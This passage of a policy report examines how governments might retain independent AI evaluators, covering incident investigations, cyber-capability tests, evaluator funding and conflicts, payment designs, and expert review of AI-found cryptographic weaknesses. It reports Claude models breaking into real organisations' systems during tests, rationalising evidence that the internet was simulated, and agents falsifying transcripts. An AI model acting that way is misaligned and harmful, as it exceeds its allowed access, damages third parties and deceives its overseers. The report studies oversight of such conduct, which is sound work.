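On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September it announced that METR would investigate. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

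These terms answer several complaints about the OpenAI investigation, but nobody outside can yet judge the result. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, includes no report on the incidents. (The METR assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published that month, is separate work.)

In August, before METR began its work, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for it and found a set that its own search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million and found no other case as serious. Having to hand over records gives a company a reason to check them, so drills under a retainer might reveal similar gaps.

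Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. It says it was hurrying to disclose the incidents and should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

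The July account correctly identified which systems the models had attacked, but its explanation proved wrong. Correcting the explanation took more than a month and required a working copy of the model, which METR did not have at OpenAI.

All four incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built, and in each a configuration error had left internet access open. UK AISI has reported an incident of its own during tests of Mythos 5. Evaluators who start within 24 hours, with a model's safeguards off, could easily repeat the mistake. A government should therefore have an isolated test environment ready and checked before it activates any evaluators, even if that slows the first day.

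Members of Congress had little influence over the inquiry. A follow-up letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether and when Anthropic would publish METR's findings in full, and whether the company would hold off on comparable training runs until METR had finished. The letter also criticised Anthropic for declining to provide information that members had requested. A retainer could have obliged METR to report to the government, but METR would still have needed Anthropic's consent to share confidential material.

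### The official test of Claude Mythos Preview

These inquiries examined what models had already done. In April 2026, Britain instead had to assess a jump in what a model could do. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, UK AISI had early access and had results before the end of the month.

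UK AISI ran the tests itself, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to a summary on a security blog, the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, and was the first to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

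A retainer would have done little to speed up this assessment, because UK AISI already had the model, the staff and the tests. It had run the same hacking exercises since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview directly with older models. An outside team with new tests could have described what Mythos Preview did but would have had more trouble showing that it was a jump from older models.

CAISI could also have requested the model under its 2024 agreement with Anthropic. METR had access to an early version at some point, apparently through its own arrangement with the company, and later compared it with Mythos 5. The detailed official findings on hacking came from a government institute's permanent staff, which is some evidence for investing in such staff before paying outsiders to stand by.

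The April result was out of date by May, when UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished the same network attack in six out of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer version also completed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, in three out of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, and UK AISI had only two such simulations. A retainer could have helped by paying outside specialists to build a harder one before the institute needed it.

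UK AISI also could not tell whether it was seeing a one-time jump in models' cyber abilities or a faster trend. In November 2025 it had estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. More staff in April would not have settled this, because the answer depended on models that did not yet exist.

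### What a small team can learn in days

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who works on AI, objects that proper testing takes much longer than schedules like these allow. METR's experience largely supports her. It drew no confident conclusions from its first visit to OpenAI, and its routine tests of new models have had similar limits.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access. It ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Ten days was evidently enough time to examine Anthropic's evidence but not to replace it with independent testing. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

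METR (2026) had tried something closer to a crisis evaluation with Mythos 5. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look quickly for an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. More days with the same tasks would have helped little, and METR said it would need more hard tasks that were ready to run.

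A first judgement may be worth having, despite Khlaaf's objection, if evaluators state its limits. METR's July proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, allows for either a full investigation or a narrower one. A full investigation would let researchers run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A narrower one could give the public some basic facts sooner.

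Ten attempts were enough for UK AISI to establish that Mythos Preview could complete a network attack that no earlier model had completed, but not to measure how often it would succeed. With three successes in ten, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The newer version's apparent improvement to six in ten could also be luck. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still come out at least three successes ahead up to about 13 per cent of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

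Khlaaf's objection is strongest when evaluators find nothing, or when officials want to know why a model misbehaved. A government can reasonably warn hospitals and banks based on three successful attacks in a simulation. But it should be much slower to lift a restriction because a small team failed to produce an attack in three days, and slower still to accept an early explanation of the model's behavior.

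A quick, sound evaluation can also fail to address the risk that officials are worried about. METR published its results on Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the US government restricted the model. METR had examined whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, but the officials were worried about a jailbreak. With METR or a cybersecurity team on retainer, the officials could have ordered a test of the jailbreak and checked whether GPT-5.5 had the same flaw.

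## Who pays the evaluators and who controls their findings

OpenAI paid METR no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but METR still had a reason to keep developers willing to invite investigators, because evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. They can also depend on donors who own shares in AI companies, on the government that hires them, and on others close to them, such as a spouse or former employer. A retainer paid by the government could make evaluators less dependent on developers, but it would also give officials a way to punish a finding they disliked.

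### Money and favours from developers

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free model use. Its free use during the OpenAI investigation was worth more than a government might pay in a year to keep a team of six on call. If METR had needed to buy that usage, it would probably have searched fewer transcripts, so a ban on free use would do more harm than good unless the government paid for the computing.

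The rule used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Tightening the rule has not left METR short of money; in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

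Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the nonprofit to accept money from developers, including payment for evaluations, as long as it discloses the payment. Transluce received nothing directly from developers in 2025 and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. It is also taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace.

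Apollo Research chose a different model, announcing in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It said that a nonprofit would struggle to keep up with demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors led by the venture firm 50Y paid for a new product team, while philanthropy still supports some of the research. According to *About Apollo*, the product is Watcher, a tool that monitors AI agents.

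Apollo gives priority to customers at the frontier of developing or using agents, so it could be hoping to sell to a developer whose models it evaluates. It could also be biased toward alarming findings about AI agents, because they are good for a company that sells agent monitoring. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its researchers and reserves some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders. These measures are sensible, but Apollo still has a financial interest in selling its product to the developers it evaluates.

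Access probably gives developers more influence than money does. METR was unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, so it let any of the four participants withdraw silently and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. The companies had no right to approve the public report, however, and METR stands by its conclusions.

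A government fee would not fix that imbalance by itself. It would help if developers agreed in advance to admit any evaluator the government sent, because they could then no longer reward a favorable report with another invitation. Even then, an evaluator that had just given the government bad news about a developer might need that developer's cooperation for its own research a month later.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

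Transluce publishes the clearest figures on its funding. In 2025 it received 6 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. It accepts no funding that would give a funder editorial control or put areas of research off limits.

Those rules prevent a donor from editing a report, but not from giving less the next year. For Transluce, the goodwill of donors who work at Anthropic matters much more than the company's share price. If a damaging report cut the value of Anthropic's shares by a tenth and the company's employees reduced their gifts in proportion, Transluce would lose about 3 per cent of its revenue. If the report annoyed those employees so much that they stopped giving, it would lose 32 per cent.

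METR refuses this kind of gift, but some of its supporters have invested in a developer. It lists money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended, much of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It also lists Schmidt Sciences, a foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. METR also thanks "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm that Anthropic named among its investors in September 2025. These announcements don't show whether the investors still own their shares.

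Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. His fortune is the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that further safety funding of as much as $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies listing their shares.

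Redwood's funding matters because its chief scientist was one of the three investigators METR sent to OpenAI. METR's ban on gifts from AI companies' employees did not apply to Redwood's funding. A government that wants to know who is paying for an evaluation has to ask who funds each person on the team, as well as who funds the organisation that signs the contract.

SecureBio, one of NIST's suppliers for chemical and biological testing, receives both philanthropic and government money. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, an unofficial database entry that needs some caution, records a $548,000 grant from Tallinn to SecureBio in 2023, which was more than the value of SecureBio's first order from NIST. A retainer could be a significant part of the income of an organisation that receives grants and orders of that size.

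These donors could push an evaluator in either direction. Those who own Anthropic stock gain from a reassuring report, but many of them fund evaluators because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they may be more impressed by an alarming report. An official therefore can't correct for donor influence by assuming that every finding is too soft.

### Spouses, colleagues and former employers

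Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, but news of the appointment came only two weeks after METR published its final report. A rule that covers only current posts would miss an appointment still under discussion. Curi reports no evidence that the marriage affected the findings.

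Christiano also worked in government. In July, Transformer described him as CAISI's head of AI safety and a former alignment lead at OpenAI. If CAISI had called in METR that month, the investigator would have been examining a model from her husband's former employer on behalf of his agency.

Ties like these are common because the field is small. METR's *November 2025 progress report* announced the hiring of an economist who had most recently worked at OpenAI, and an Anthropic employee has since moved to METR. According to Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, the nonprofit's technical staff include researchers from Google DeepMind, and its head of governance previously led the US centre that is now CAISI. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. They are right, so a rule against all former lab employees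 would exclude many of the best testers.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the broadest criticism of these arrangements. It maps the links between AI companies, charities and the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR and Transluce. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks whether anyone would trust a group to judge BP and Shell if its money came from a charity with the same backers as the oil companies.

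Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, in which staff imagine publishing every potential conflict in full and consider whether an unaffiliated, reasonable person would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He expected evaluators to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure damages public trust whatever any individual has done. Transferring shares to a charity removes the donor's personal profit, but the charity still has more to give away if the shares rise.

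People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to its AEF-1 standard. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so evaluators wrote the standard by which they ask others to judge their independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman lists what he considers its gaps:

- The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
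- Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.
- The rules on family, friends and colleagues are weak.
- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- Nothing prevents an evaluator from softening a report to protect its future access.

Bak-Coleman documents connections but identifies no finding that a donor or former employer changed. METR has published awkward facts, such as agents falsifying their transcripts at OpenAI, which is some evidence that these ties have not captured it. But Bak-Coleman is right that trust has to come from outsiders. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives also regard existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. That would give those officials an easy reason to ignore an unwelcome finding in a crisis, so the agency should deal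 with the most obvious ties when it chooses its suppliers.

### When the government is the paymaster

A government that pays evaluators has its own interests. The administration restricted Anthropic's models in June (see KQ2) and also asked OpenAI to offer its strongest model only to partners that officials had approved. Officials who have just restricted a model would naturally prefer a finding that it is dangerous, while an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead might prefer a finding that the danger is minor.

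CAISI's recent history shows how much control politicians can have over a testing body. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while it carried out the president's new executive order. CNN later reported that CAISI had been told to stop communicating with the public and that even meetings with other agencies were off limits. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, an AP story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The evidence for the halt is strong, but the account of who ordered it and why rests on anonymous sources.

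The centre's leaders have also changed quickly. In April the administration dropped a plan for a former Anthropic researcher to run it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). AP reported that the researcher lost the job within days of being hired and that the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November, AP reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House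 office, citing two anonymous former officials.

Critics told AP that the arrangement could lead officials to alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. CAISI had little influence over the June restrictions, so evaluators who reported through the White House might get their findings to a decision-maker sooner, but they would be giving them to the people with the strongest political reasons to keep them quiet. Moving the testing to the NSA, which CNN said some officials favoured, would probably make publication even less likely.

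The on-call fee would give officials little power over a large evaluator. At $250,000, it is about 0.35 per cent of what METR raised in those six months, so METR could easily afford to lose it. A small university group that lost the fee might have to dismiss the people it had hired to do the work. Officials could also withhold clearances, classified tests and unreleased models from any evaluator, and these would be harder to replace than the money.

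An evaluator with several government customers depends less on any one of them. METR receives support from UK AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research developed tests for deception under a contract with UK AISI. A US official who dropped either organisation over an unwelcome finding could not end all of its government work. But a government might reasonably worry about sharing secrets with a team that also works for other governments.

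AP put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. A fully idle team costing $1 million a year would take a tenth of that. An agency that has to defend its budget every year may be tempted to cut a supplier whose findings cause trouble.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

There is good evidence from environmental auditing that the way auditors are paid changes what they report. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires certain polluting plants to submit environmental audits. Plants ordinarily choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

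The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other technicians to repeat a sample of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. According to the repeat measurements, the true share was 59 per cent. Auditors had often reported a figure just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. This suggests that the incentives caused most of the problem, and that replacing a few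 dishonest auditors would not have solved it.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The plants had a reason to cut pollution because the regulator could penalise them once it received accurate reports.

Governments can conclude fairly confidently from the experiment that someone other than the developer should pay the evaluators. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The pool's managers also had no reason to want a plant to pass or fail, so the experiment doesn't show whether evaluators would be honest with a government that wanted a particular answer.

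Repeat checks would also work differently for AI because there would be fewer findings to check. An auditor in Gujarat produced many readings, so checking a fraction of them could reveal a pattern. A government that activates a retainer once every five years would have only one real finding to check in that time. Two drills a year would add ten more findings, which the agency could grade because it would already know what the models can do. Paying evaluators partly for accuracy in drills would be a practical version of what the researchers did in Gujarat.

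### Who pays and who chooses

Ways of paying AI evaluators differ in who can stop payment and who chooses the evaluators. A developer that hires its own evaluator controls both, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

| Design | Who can end the payment | Who picks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct retainer | The agency, by not renewing it | The agency |
| Compulsory levy on developers, spent by an agency | The legislature, though the agency can still drop a supplier | The agency |
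| Central pool with assignment by lot | The pool's board, or the contributors if they pay voluntarily | Chance, among qualified teams |
| Clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists | Developers, by not opting in, while the clearinghouse can withdraw accreditation | The clearinghouse |

A direct retainer is the quickest arrangement to set up because the agency needs only a contract and a budget. It ends any financial reliance on developers but leaves officials in control of payment and selection. If one supplier keeps producing findings that embarrass the administration, the agency can give the next task order to another supplier without disclosing the true reason.

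Under a levy, developers pay for the evaluators but cannot choose or dismiss them. The sums would be small. If five developers split the on-call fees of three teams at $250,000 per team, each developer would pay $150,000 a year. But a levy only changes where the agency gets its money, so if the same officials select the evaluators, political pressure is as much of a problem as under a direct retainer. A levy also requires legislation, and developers would probably lobby over the rate.

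A central pool with random assignment comes closest to the Gujarat design. Suppose four teams are qualified to test a model's cyber abilities and one of them is too lenient. A developer or an official who wanted mild findings could choose that team every time, but a random draw would pick it only a quarter of the time. The draw takes minutes, so it needn't delay an activation if every team in the pool already has a contract and can log in to the developer's systems. The pool would have to group teams by field so that biologists aren't sent to investigate a network attack.

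An evaluation clearinghouse is the most developed proposal of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Fees from developers that opted in would fund the system. The paper notes that companies now either produce their own safety evaluations or choose the outsiders who do, and contrasts this with crash tests for cars and the accredited auditors of public companies' accounts.

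The Federation favors private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It therefore wants Congress to give agencies a role in overseeing private evaluators rather than rely on the agencies for neutral technical work. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so a president who can control the people who run it can influence which auditors it accredits and perhaps which ones it assigns. Assigning auditors by lot, from a list that officials could not change during a crisis, would reduce that risk.

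The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness in a capability jump than in regular auditing, which is the proposal's main focus. A developer that expected a bad finding could refuse to join, leaving the clearinghouse without the developer's money or consent to an audit. Customers and investors might shun a company that stayed out, but that pressure works too slowly to help an official who has to decide by the end of the week.

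The best of these arrangements would be a compulsory levy paid into a separately governed pool, with evaluators assigned at random, but it would need a new law and probably take years to set up. In the meantime, an agency that retains evaluators directly could adopt random assignment on its own. It could sign several evaluators and publish a rule that it will choose at random among the teams that are available and have no conflict of interest. The agency would have to give up a fixed ranking of suppliers, which makes ordering simplest, but a random order is just as quick to apply.

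### What to put in the contract

The contract should require each evaluator to declare, for every named team member, any job or paid work for an AI developer in the previous two years, any shares or options in a developer, and any close relative who works for a developer or sits on its board. It should also require them to declare job offers, including informal ones, and forbid the team to discuss employment with a developer while testing its model. These rules would close most of the gaps in personnel checks that Bak-Coleman identified.

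A conflict of interest involving one developer need not disqualify someone from evaluating other developers' models. A person who left Anthropic last year could still test an OpenAI model, unless shares in a rival or a promised job gave them a reason to want a bad result. The agency should keep a list of who may work on which company's models and update it every few months, because nobody will have time to investigate marriages and shareholdings during an activation. The agency should also do this screening itself, because a developer should not decide who is independent enough to judge it on the public's behalf. OpenAI may screen Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for OpenAI's own purposes but should not replace the agency's screening.

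Evaluators could follow Transluce's model and disclose the share of their revenue that comes from each developer and its employees. The contract should also require them to disclose free computing, product sales to developers, and donors' stakes in AI companies. Evaluators can't force donors to reveal their investments, so the agency could require evaluators to ask anyone who supplies more than 5 per cent of their revenue about such stakes and to report a refusal. Evaluators should send officials a short statement of these interests with their first finding. In its assessments of companies, METR already discloses conflicts it has been unable to remove.

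Fixed terms protect evaluators from a government that dislikes their work. NIST can drop its chemical and biological suppliers at the end of any year, so a three-year commitment would be safer. US agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience even during its term, so the contract should also require the agency to pay each year's fee in advance. If the agency wants to drop a supplier early, an official outside the office that received the supplier's findings should have to approve the reason in writing. Failing a drill should remain a valid reason, or the fixed term would also protect evaluators who do poor work.

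The evaluator also needs a right to publish findings that the government would prefer to withhold. The three-way agreement already limits what a developer can remove from a public version, but officials could still hold back the whole report, as they have apparently done with CAISI's. One solution is to give officials the full finding immediately and let the evaluators publish an unclassified version after 60 days, unless a named official gives a specific security reason in writing. If the finding was classified, cleared evaluators could send it to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. Officials might be more reluctant to order a test if they can't withhold the results, but the delay gives them time to act before publication.

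Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assignment, and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but they know about the dispute before the results arrive. Evaluators on retainer should have the same right to speak publicly if an official narrows the question or withholds a model from them.

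Team members may also disagree with their own employer. They should be able to attach a dissent to the finding, and the contract should bar the evaluator from punishing them for it. Evaluators' existing rules could serve as a starting point. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* treats it as retaliation to penalise someone for reporting a suspected breach of its policy in good faith.

For the most important decisions, the government should give two teams the same question. They should work separately and hand in their first findings before seeing each other's. Suppose each team has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), but this rises to about 18 per cent if half of each team's misses come from a blind spot they share.

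The second team should therefore have different funders, and preferably different methods and a different professional circle. A member of the AI Evaluator Forum paired with a federal research centre that takes no developer money would be a better check than two Forum members with overlapping donors and advisers. The agency would pay for two evaluations, and in some fields it may struggle to find a second team. If only one team is available at first, a second could rerun its most important tests a few days later.

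When the teams disagree, the official should receive both findings and a note on which tests produced different results. Averaging the findings would hide the most useful information, because one team may have found a way to draw out an ability that the other missed.

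## What universities and federal research centres can add

Universities and federal research centres are the obvious places to find a second team from a different professional circle. They also employ specialists whom AI evaluators seldom hire, such as number theorists, virologists and power engineers. METR or UK AISI can establish that a model solves problems earlier models could not. But if only a few specialists can judge how significant a solution is, a government needs some of those specialists on call.

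### Judging a break in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

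A general AI tester could not have judged this jump alone. Suppose a model finds a faster attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a type of cryptography that secures much of the web. The best known attack using ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack taking 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. Yet a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to recover one key. If the attack took 2⁷⁰ steps, the same machine would need about 20 minutes. Someone has to work out which case applies, and how soon improvements might bring a 2¹⁰⁰-step attack down to 2⁷⁰.

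If an attack is practical to run, it is easy to check. The agency generates a new key, keeps the secret half and asks the developer to recover it, which the developer can do without revealing the method. If the attack would take too much computation to run, cryptographers have to read the proof, try the method on much smaller keys and judge whether the computation needed grows with key size as predicted.

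Nobody has said publicly which kind of check the December findings received, and the companies named no outside expert who had examined them. The firmest confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA, and Martin does not say whether British cryptographers repeated the work. On 2 December, three US agencies had announced that the discoveries affected some systems in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Two companies found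 weaknesses separately, which is some further reassurance, though they did not say whether they had found the same ones.

Outside academics played a much more visible part in judging a different set of results from Anthropic, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic shared these results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of cryptographers. The group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) 14 days later.

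The most prominent result was an attack for quantum computers. It takes roughly n^(poly(k) × log n) steps, where n is the size of each component of the lattice, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. The standards use n = 256. An official who ignored poly(k) and the formula's hidden constants would calculate 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which large ordinary computers can manage. The cryptographers estimated that attacking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

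They also noticed that the attack's advantage grows with n, whereas the standards keep n fixed and gain strength by increasing k. They therefore advised organisations to keep moving to the standards, at the highest security level each application can support, even though they expected the attack to improve. This advice required people who knew how the standards use the mathematics, because a proof checker can only confirm that a theorem is true.

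The conditions for this review were unusually favourable. Anthropic wanted it, the work was not classified, and the reviewers needed papers rather than access to an unreleased model. Members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group serve in a personal capacity, so no university had to sign a contract. A retainer might have saved little time here, but it would have been more useful for the secret findings, which only people with permission to see them could check.

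Even the lattice papers were hard to keep secret. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers briefed on them, posted a hash of the main paper's title, a code that would later prove he had known the title without revealing it. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) recounts how another man used two AI models to guess titles until one matched the hash. False claims that RSA, another widely used form of encryption, had been broken were already circulating (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Germany's cybersecurity agency had its own experts review the rumour (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). A government should prepare a public statement before it briefs a wide circle of academics.

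Too much secrecy can also keep experts from informing the public. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observed that academic cryptographers had said little about the private findings. As he understands it, those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Other specialists tried to infer the affected algorithms from the NSA's guidance. If a government put every leading cryptographer on a retainer with a strict secrecy clause, nobody the public trusts would be free to correct a rumour. It would be better to give only a few of them security clearance and agree beforehand on what they may say, such as which common systems are safe.

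### Why a university lab is hard to call in

A professor can join a call within the hour, but getting a whole laboratory working on a crisis within days is much harder. Faculty have courses to teach, and US universities typically leave them free for concentrated research only in the summer. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of US computer science, normally pays senior researchers no more than two months' salary a year across all its grants, because it regards research as part of their university job. Doctoral students do much of the hands-on work, and taking them off their theses for a month could delay their degrees. A retainer for a laboratory should therefore pay for a few research engineers who aren't teaching or working toward a degree.

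Many of those students could not do classified work anyway. People on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, and only US citizens can get security clearances. Among senior experts, five of the 21 cryptographers in the review group list only institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France. The NSA is considering whether to require clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such a rule would help contain dangerous findings, but it could exclude some of the people best able to assess them.

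Universities also have their own rules about secrecy. MIT does classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate federal research centre, rather than on its main campus. Stanford's openness policy bars classified research. These rules are partly about principle, but universities also have a legal reason to be careful. Under US export controls, foreign students can generally work on university research without a licence as long as the university is free to publish the results. A laboratory that accepts a secrecy clause can lose that exemption and may then have to keep some of its foreign students off the project.

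Academics have a reason to publish beyond university policy, since they get jobs, grants and promotions largely through their publications. The cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers urged AI companies to share their findings, including failed attempts and which systems had resisted attack. An academic who spends three weeks on a classified finding may have nothing to publish afterwards. The 60-day publication clause suggested for evaluators would help when the finding is unclassified. For classified work, the government could at least pay well and let academics publish any general method that reveals nothing about the model.

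A shortage of computing power hinders a university group less when it reads a proof than when it tests a model. In early 2024, Stanford's natural language processing group, one of the best known, had fewer than 100 of the specialised chips used in AI research. Meta was then planning to have 350,000 of a single type. METR had free use of the models when it searched OpenAI's transcripts, and a university group could hardly have afforded those searches without it. The government or the developer would have to supply the computing power, and the group would need working accounts before the crisis.

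A professor usually can't sign a research contract, because the university is the legal party and its contracts office has to settle liability, ownership, publication and overheads. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US research institutions and federal agencies, lead researchers estimated that administrative requirements took up 44 per cent of the time they had for federally funded research. The partnership has also written a standard agreement for passing work from one university to another, so that offices don't negotiate each one from scratch. An AI agency could similarly get ten universities to accept one standard agreement, then add laboratories to it as needed.

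University researchers aren't necessarily independent of AI companies either. In March 2025, OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models to a consortium of 15 research institutions, including MIT and Harvard. That isn't evidence that anyone there would soften a finding, and a university with thousands of staff depends on one company much less than a small evaluator might. But a laboratory may get most of its computing from a single developer, so the agency needs to ask how much the laboratory, rather than the university, depends on developers.

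Expertise can create conflicts of interest. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of the cryptographers' review group who works at IBM Research, helped design the two standards at issue in Anthropic's lattice attack. A designer could be slow to admit a design is weak, but will also know its weak points better than almost anyone. Because the field is so small, the agency should include people like him and make sure they don't judge alone.

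### Hiring a professor or contracting a group

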